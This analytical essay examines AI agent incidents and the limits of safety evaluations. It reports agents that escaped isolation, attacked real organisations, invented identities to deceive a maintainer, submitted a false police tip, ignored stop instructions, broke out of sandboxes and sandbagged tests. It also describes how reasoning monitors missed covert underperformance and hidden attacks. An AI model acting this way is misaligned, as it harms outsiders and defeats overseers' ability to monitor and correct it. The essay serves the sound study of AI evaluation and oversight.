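Much of this supports the charge of negligence. AISI had opened internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and set up no live monitoring. It had misconfigured some prompts, which made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models with safety training had not seemed to need this instruction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it was the institute that had "accidentally attacked other companies".

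Negligence does not explain the differences between models. AISI's figures imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The true gap may be smaller, because the runs were not fully independent: later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also found that in some runs an agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Open internet access allowed an agent to reach a real maintainer, but it does not explain why the agent tried to deceive that person.

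Anthropic's incidents vary in the same way. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes four hacking tests in which Anthropic told its models they had no internet access when they did. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target and tried eight times to quit, but the setup didn't allow it. It then attacked a stranger's machine. It considered whether the machine belonged to an outsider in only 1% of its written reasoning.

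Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, said that the agents in the Anthropic case had done "exactly what human beings told them to do". That is close to the truth for a model that was told to hack a target and given false information about where the target was. Seth's description doesn't fit everything in Anthropic's October report on its models' behaviour on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page.

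| Incident | What the people in charge did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Set some impossible tasks and reportedly left the system unchecked for days | Escaped isolation, worked together and attacked Hugging Face |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Opened internet access, disabled filters and misconfigured some prompts | Invented identities and tried to plant malicious code |
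| Anthropic's four hacking tests | Gave the models internet access by mistake and told them they had none | Attacked real organisations |
| Anthropic's example tasks on random web pages | Banned logins, purchases and personal data, but not form submissions | Sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police |
| Anthropic's form-filling evaluation | Told the model to stop before submitting | Submitted the forms |

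A company that saw only negligence in these cases would build better sandboxes. Those would protect outsiders during tests, but customers buy agents to give them internet access, and a tendency to work around restrictions would still cause trouble there. Anthropic calls this tendency "persistence" and is changing its training to reduce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). A company that saw only misconduct might retrain the model and keep running tests that nobody watches. Anthropic has also worked on containment, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run and alerts a person.

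Neither change deals with what happened after the incidents. Claude submitted the false police tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7. NPR reports that outside researchers found further OpenAI incidents, which they say the company knew about and did not disclose. These are institutional failures, and Dignum's proposed reporting duties would address them. The case for those duties is the most useful part of the responsibility argument, and it holds whether or not the agents also have dangerous tendencies.

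Critics who blame institutions rather than AI agents still have to decide which institution is responsible. An outside partner built all four of Anthropic's hacking tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it and the partner had misunderstood each other about the internet connection. Companies can therefore still shift responsibility between them, as in Crawford's shell game, even if no one mentions a rogue agent.

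### Harms outside the sandbox

A better-sealed sandbox would have protected the police and the maintainer, but it would also have hidden how people respond to what an agent does. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluators need to study those responses, because context determines whether a capability causes harm, and the main approach to safety evaluation, testing capabilities, leaves out most of that context. They propose adding two layers of evaluation, one for what happens when people use a system and one for its effects on the wider systems it becomes part of, such as institutions and the economy.

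The false tip is a small example. Filling in a web form is an ordinary skill, and a benchmark could well count the completed form as a success. But this form belonged to a police tip line, and the potential for harm depended on that and on whether the spam filter caught the message, which it did. If thousands of such tips arrived, detectives might stop trusting the line, and testing one agent on one form would not reveal that.

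The attack on the open-source project also failed because of a person near the agent, a suspicious maintainer who refused the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The same agent might have succeeded against a volunteer who was tired or had less time.

People can also become less careful as a system improves. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn that users are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches nine in ten of them, so 1% of cases end badly. A better agent makes mistakes in only 4% of cases, but its reviewer has come to trust it and catches only half of them. Then 2% of cases end badly, twice as many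 as before, even though the agent's benchmark score has risen from 90% to 96%.

The critics' examples mostly involve workers and public services. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, by the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and colleagues, has covered Amazon's surveillance of its delivery drivers and Seattle's use of AI to process 911 calls. A test of how often a program sorts recorded emergency calls correctly would not show whether panicking callers give it the right information, whether dispatchers feel able to overrule it, or which neighbourhoods end up waiting longer for an ambulance.

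Experts disagree about how serious such harms are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but 20th when specialists in each risk rated its severity.

Weidinger and colleagues want to supplement capability tests, and for some dangers those tests have to come first. Studying how a system affects institutions usually requires releasing it, which is too late if the fear is a single catastrophic attack. A low capability score is reassuring about hacking, because an agent that truly can't write working malware won't succeed as a hacker in any context. But a low score is alarming for an agent that sorts emergency calls, which can do more harm if it sorts them badly. Evaluators who test only for dangerous abilities will miss harms caused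 by incompetence, and finding those usually takes studies of agents in actual use.

### Does talk of the future distract from the present?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, made the distraction argument with Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major in March 2023. They were responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. They wrote that the harms of AI come from people and companies deploying it now, and that imagined utopias and apocalypses distract from those harms.

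Bender and Hanna, who works at DAIR, have kept making the case since. In a 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity.

These researchers argue that the autonomy people fear in AI is largely something readers project onto text. They also argue that frightening stories make the products look powerful, which helps the companies selling them. In their view, because politicians, journalists and funders have limited time and money, whatever they give to imagined future systems takes some away from people whom AI harms now.

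In *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) discuss Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, some of which had posted about founding a religion and ending the age of humans. They describe agents as engineering pipelines that connect a language model to other programs. A model trained on Reddit will produce Reddit-like replies when it receives Reddit-like text, they write, and people then mistake this interactive fiction for autonomy. Humans could also post on the site while appearing to be agents.

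That account was reasonable for Moltbook, but it fits the events of the following summer less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also exchanged messages, and investigators studied about 70,000 of them, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Although these agents were also engineering pipelines, they used the messages to recruit each other and hand out assignments, and the result was a break-in at a real company. Critics can reject the language of rogue machines and still find the machines dangerous. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes researchers' calls for a slowdown seriously.

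*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim about hype, that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and their investment made others worry about where AI was heading. It adds that even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still need to show that the extra money made present harms harder to address.

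The final step is the easiest to test, at least for the general public. In three preregistered online experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits, then asked how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

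The study had enough participants that it would probably have detected a large distraction effect. But reading a few headlines is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. Survey respondents can also worry about every risk at once, while a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out where research money went would require grant records.

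Indirect evidence from experts and lawmakers suggests that concern about autonomous agents has not shut out other concerns. In the survey of 272 experts, no single worry dominated. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8%, the centralisation of power by 23.5%, disinformation by 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities, which tied for fourth place, by 21.6%. Lawmakers also kept acting on present harms during 2026. Bender and Hanna's own episode notes list Minnesota's ban on apps that make fake nude pictures and Norway's near-ban on AI in elementary schools. But the distraction argument depends on how many more such laws there would have been without the concern about agents, which nobody can say.

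Fear of agents might even help the ethics researchers' cause. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) treats the year's incidents as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Bender and Hanna would reject the fear, but rules on testing and incident reporting, if written broadly enough, would cover a faulty hospital system as well as a hacking agent. Rules written only for the most powerful models, as people worried about catastrophe often propose, would probably not cover the hospital system.

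### An ethics case against autonomy itself

Mitchell signed the 2023 statement with Gebru and Bender, but the paper that Mitchell and three colleagues published two years later treats autonomy as a danger in itself. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months after the paper came out. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides |
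|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Their first premise is that each step up this scale shifts some control from people to the system. They then examine how this shift affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and equity. Some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying language model and exist at every level. Others grow with autonomy. An agent that can read a user's messages and post on social media could publish private details, and one with access to a bank account could empty it. For some values, such as efficiency, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. They conclude that full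 autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, so developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Like Dignum, Mitchell and colleagues doubt that software has genuine agency, but they don't think this makes it safer. They think the danger comes from people giving up control, and that people remain responsible for that choice. They can therefore worry about autonomous systems without attributing motives to the software. Their section on safety draws on the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment popular with alignment researchers in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing a harmless goal too well.

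The argument rests on a review of product claims, news stories and earlier research, but it includes no measurements of how harm changes with autonomy. Its conclusion is also in tension with its own analysis, in which agents become more helpful at each level because they need less guidance.

The definition of full autonomy is a bigger problem because the paper uses the term in two ways. In the table of levels, any system that writes and runs new code counts as fully autonomous. That would cover ordinary coding agents, including SWE-agent, which writes a short script to reproduce a bug. Elsewhere the paper reserves the term for systems that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". By that standard, a coding agent in a sandbox is acceptable only as long as the sandbox stays sealed. In Anthropic's hacking tests, one wrong network setting removed a constraint that both the company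 and the model assumed was in place.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep semi-autonomous agents under human control, with reliable ways to override them. They also ask for new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits and can't override the constraints people set, so despite their differences with METR, they want more testing of agents.

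## Can testing behaviour show that an agent is safe?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to verify that agents stay within their intended limits. Many alignment researchers doubt that behavioural tests can ever verify this, even with sound tasks and an accurate grader. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies conclude that a model is safe because their tests found nothing dangerous.
2. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one.
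3. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.
4. Behaviour alone therefore can't settle whether a model is safe, so researchers have to study its internal computations.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) defends the first three steps and concludes that tests should not be the main way to ensure safety. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the fourth step is appealing because a sophisticated deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to believe this but now argues against it.

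### What companies infer from a clean result

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model could help an expert create a new biological threat. Astra scored below the danger threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need its strictest biological safeguards. In cybersecurity, however, Astra reached the highest danger level. OpenAI justifies releasing it despite this by citing safeguards, monitoring and evidence that the model behaves well.

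As models improve, companies can less often claim that a model is incapable of harm, so their safety claims depend more on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Tests of propensities are also hard to interpret when they find no bad behaviour. OpenAI gave agents very hard hacking tasks and planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't show that it would respect every boundary, and it expanded its caveats about such results six days after publication.

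Even without any deception, an agent that passes every test may still misbehave in use. If it never misbehaves in 1,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 cases in every million similar tasks. Real tasks may differ from the tests, and then this limit may not hold.

Anthropic writes its safety argument for each new model as a list of changes from the previous one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi likes this format but worries that the company will dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds.

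### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the ability measured in a test and the ability the model has. Barnett and Thiergart give an example. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first try and all of them when allowed several attempts.

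A model's safety training can also hide its abilities. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. The true figure is probably in between, and OpenAI sensibly uses the higher one to judge danger.

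Barnett and Thiergart say that tests can never put an upper limit on a model's ability. Tests cannot prove such a limit, but if a model fails a task after evaluators have tried hard to get it to succeed, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this for misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training, but these advantages disappear if someone steals the model.

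A model acting on its own is harder to assess because it might use abilities that no evaluator found. Evaluators can try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model on examples of a task done successfully, but no such examples exist for tasks that people can't do. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators will see warning signs in time, because the milder ability that would serve as a warning might appear at the same time as the dangerous one.

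A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid having abilities removed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the goals in a model's instructions strongly influenced this behaviour.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

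The experiment shows that Astra can hide poor effort when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being "very worried" that Astra already underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage when it tested Astra on simulated safety research, but this is only mildly reassuring if one accepts the argument from absence.

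### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, became a prominent problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. Apollo said it could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to this awareness. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic still considered the model safe but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic.

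The rates below come from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, OpenAI's system card, and the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Called out the testers or refused to answer | about 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mentioned being tested in its reasoning (Apollo's tests) | 27.7% |
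| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at two levels of reasoning effort | 41.1% and 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentioned being tested during simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

These methods are too different to combine into one trend, but within each of them the newer model scores higher.

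How much this matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves at rate *q* when it takes a situation to be real. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is (1 − *a*)*q*. If the observed rate is 0.2% and the model recognises half the tests, *q* is 0.4%, which is still low. If it recognises 99% of them, *q* is 20%.

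An awareness rate of 50% therefore doesn't by itself make a test worthless. But models may recognise many more tests than they mention, or may most easily recognise the tests that matter most. A chance to disable a company's security, for example, probably looks more staged than a routine bug fix. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

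Anthropic's latest sandbox tests show how hard such results are to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

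Awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.2 recognised as tests about 92% of the scenarios that Mythos 5 would have failed. If it recognised 43%, the rate in Anthropic's other audits, its failure rate would have fallen only to about 22%. This suggests that much of the improvement is real, but the sandbox may have been easier to recognise than the audits.

OpenAI has somewhat better evidence for Astra because it used 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Astra received 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%, so those cases don't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognized tests without saying so.

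A more direct approach is to change what the model believes about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 only went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint not to cheat. Still, the experiment measures an effect on behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 hardly does this.

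Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tasks where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

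Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes noticed mistakes in it. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the result is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before overstepping. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* treats the 12% rate as strong evidence of misalignment, which is a stronger conclusion than the institute draws.

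### Chimps and schemers

Some researchers doubt the evidence that models deceive anyone. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examine research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, so their criticism comes from inside the field. They compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

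The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such stories without working out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the animal. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published the results.

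Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- **Studies lack proper controls.** One paper warned governments about sandbagging after telling or training models to underperform. Obedience would explain the result.
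- **The theory is weak.** A model with conflicting instructions about shutting itself down sounds menacing when it wavers. If it wavered in the same way between two desserts, nobody would worry.
- **The language goes too far.** A study concluded that models know when they are being tested, but it had only shown that they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations.

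Mayne reports in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some researchers said the paper summed up problems they had seen for years, while others argued privately that it missed the point. Mayne suspects that the two groups disagree about how far the criticisms apply to work on scheming, and about how much evaluation quality matters. On the first question, Mayne points readers to a response by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

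The anecdotes can reasonably be defended as showing that a behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote a paper on a simulated stock trader that lied about insider trading, and that paper claimed only that such behaviour could occur. On Mayne's account, one good example is enough to list something as a threat, but deciding how much money and attention it deserves requires knowing how often it happens.

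Some of the 2025 criticisms are now weaker. The agent that invented several people to deceive a software maintainer was dealing with a real person rather than a fictional character. Experimental controls have also improved. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The dispute over whether a model "knows" it is being tested also matters less now, because if adding one sentence changes how often a model cheats, the test is biased whatever the model understands.

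Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, makes a broader criticism. Ngo thinks many proposed evaluations don't measure anything rigorously, won't stay informative as models improve, don't test a clearly worrying ability, and wouldn't lead to a useful response if the result were bad. Ngo offers this as a concern, not a firm conclusion, and still supports funding people to work on evaluations.

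Zvi asks what test result would have changed Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2's hacking ability. If a company can't say before a test which results would change its verdict, a better test won't help much.

### Interpretability has the same problem

None of this establishes the alignment researchers' conclusion, because even if behaviour can't prove that a model is safe, it doesn't follow that studying its internals can.

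Nanda calls the argument an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability also fails. Nanda argues that interpretability methods make errors, cannot be checked against known right answers, and cannot easily prove that deception is absent. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one. This applies the second step of the alignment researchers' argument to the inside of the model.

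Researchers are nowhere near understanding 99.9% of a model, which a defender might argue would be enough. One commenter on Nanda's essay wrote that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model it covered. Another problem is superposition, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping patterns, so researchers can't read them off one at a time.

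Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control* discussed interpretability research's shift from seeking perfect understanding to solving practical problems. He also discussed fading enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

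Nanda is not very confident in this forecast. Large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people haven't. For now, Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods, and interpretability is useful among them because its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models, internal checks miss 30%, and their errors are independent, only 6% get past both. But if the internal checks miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, they add nothing, and 20% still get past both.

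### What internal methods have added

Interpretability has already been useful in evaluations. Anthropic found that internal patterns linked to "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. It then used a technique called activation steering to suppress such patterns while the model was running. Transformer reports that the model mentioned being tested much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement. The original test scores could not have shown this.

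The same experiment on Opus 4.6 gave a less clear result. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. But considering whether a request is a test may also help it spot malicious users, in which case suppression removes a real safeguard. The method also did little to reduce unvoiced awareness, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

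Internal evidence can also help distinguish an accident from misconduct. When Mythos 5 took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, Anthropic's analysis indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. Summerfield and colleagues would probably object to the word "aware", with some justification, because researchers have to infer what an internal pattern means. But a developer who sees such a pattern has reason to change the training as well as clarify the instructions.

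Such methods are becoming more necessary because written reasoning is getting less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of similar length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI is now looking into monitors that read models' internal activity.

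Interpretability and agent evaluation compete for staff and money, but the evidence from each depends on the other. Anthropic needed behavioural tests to find out what the suppressed patterns did, and could not have judged how far to trust those tests without suppressing the patterns. A sound safety argument would use both methods, along with monitoring after release, since neither can guarantee that a model is safe.

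Behaviour also remains the more persuasive evidence when it suggests that an agent is unsafe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

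## Do evaluations restrain AI companies or serve them?

The team that became METR initially thought developers might release a catastrophic AI system for one of two reasons. They might wrongly believe it was safe, or they might know it was risky but go ahead because they expected a rival to do something worse. A good test could correct the mistaken belief. If every company had also agreed beforehand to stop at the same test result, none would have to worry that stopping meant losing to someone less careful.

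METR began with a test of autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In early 2023, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 fell far short of this. In one attempt it searched a file, found nothing, and then summarized matches it had made up. METR hoped to write good standards while models were still this weak, persuade friendly companies to sign up to them, and then offer governments a finished set of rules to make compulsory.

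Apollo Research's strategy also depends on governments passing laws that require independent audits and action when an audit finds a problem. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, argues that relying on such laws makes evaluations harmful. The adviser says that the laws don't exist, that evaluators have taken over the job of proving danger when companies should have to prove safety, and that evaluators depend on those companies for access and staff.

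### What the law asks of outside evaluators

The claim that the laws don't exist is about half right. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states also require system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside evaluator, which is one of the requirements Anthropic proposes to add. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

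The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and can restrict or withdraw it. METR has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on assessing loss of control.

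In the United States, outside audits still depend mostly on companies' promises. Leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in autumn 2026 to use independent auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's proposed federal law would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would also include a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one, and a power to block risky models.

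Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in a framework OpenAI proposed, including evaluations for severe risks, depend on groundwork that the framework doesn't mention. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argues that mature research could take decades, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. This has partly worked, since the voluntary policies became a foundation for the state and European laws. METR's staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence and access, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

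Revisable commitments are a problem because a company can revise them at a convenient moment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025, when tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, Anthropic released the model with third-level protections. By then it had set rough thresholds for the fourth level but had not defined the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

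The tests did restrain Anthropic here, because they triggered stronger safeguards. Karnofsky could also defend the revision as the normal way to improve an early policy. But METR's original plan needed commitments that rivals could rely on, which they can't do if the company is free to rewrite them.

Writing the promise into law doesn't fully solve this. Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy. Zvi worries that a less willing company could satisfy a reporting law on paper without changing much.

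### Who has to prove what?

Leading AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The ControlAI adviser thinks this disagreement is a reason to stop, and that a company should have to show beyond reasonable doubt that its research won't kill everyone. Evaluators, by contrast, let the research continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute says it does not aim to declare any system safe.

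Evaluators didn't create this arrangement, though. In most countries, people may sell a new technology until lawmakers restrict it. Medicines are an exception, which the United States took decades to establish. Since 1938, drugmakers there have had to show that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 that they also work, which they do by running trials. A law that put the burden of proof on AI companies would also need tests, and probably more of them.

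An important difference from drug trials is that tests of an agent's behaviour cannot yet produce convincing evidence of safety. Who carries the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for the most powerful models. If the companies carried it, they would have to stop now. The adviser wants this outcome, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny would find it absurd, and no evaluation can settle how much risk is acceptable.

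Anthropic has already taken on part of the burden of proof by publishing risk reports that argue the danger from its models is acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR could publish these findings but could not make Anthropic act on them, and a burden of proof does little to restrain a company that faces no consequences for failing to meet it.

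### Access on the companies' terms

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and says that METR wanted formal arrangements. METR, which has never claimed to be a regulator, did some of this work under confidentiality agreements, with no formal permission to warn anyone if it found something worrying.

The ControlAI adviser reports hearing from insiders that they can't criticise AI companies publicly for fear of losing access. This is anonymous hearsay, but METR has confirmed a milder version. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether agents inside the companies could start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise. METR set a high bar for objecting to redactions,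 tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant.

METR deserves credit for admitting this, and readers can allow for it. But another of the pilot's rules let a company drop out without any announcement. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results looked bad, the public would not know.

METR's terms have improved since its early evaluations. The last row of the table comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which describes a separate agreement for six METR employees to work inside Anthropic.

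| METR's work | Could the company block publication? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evaluations | Yes | Anything, since it had to approve the report |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently | Non-public information about itself |
| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Not the overall conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Not findings on risks, incidents or practices | Narrowly defined items, and METR can object in public |

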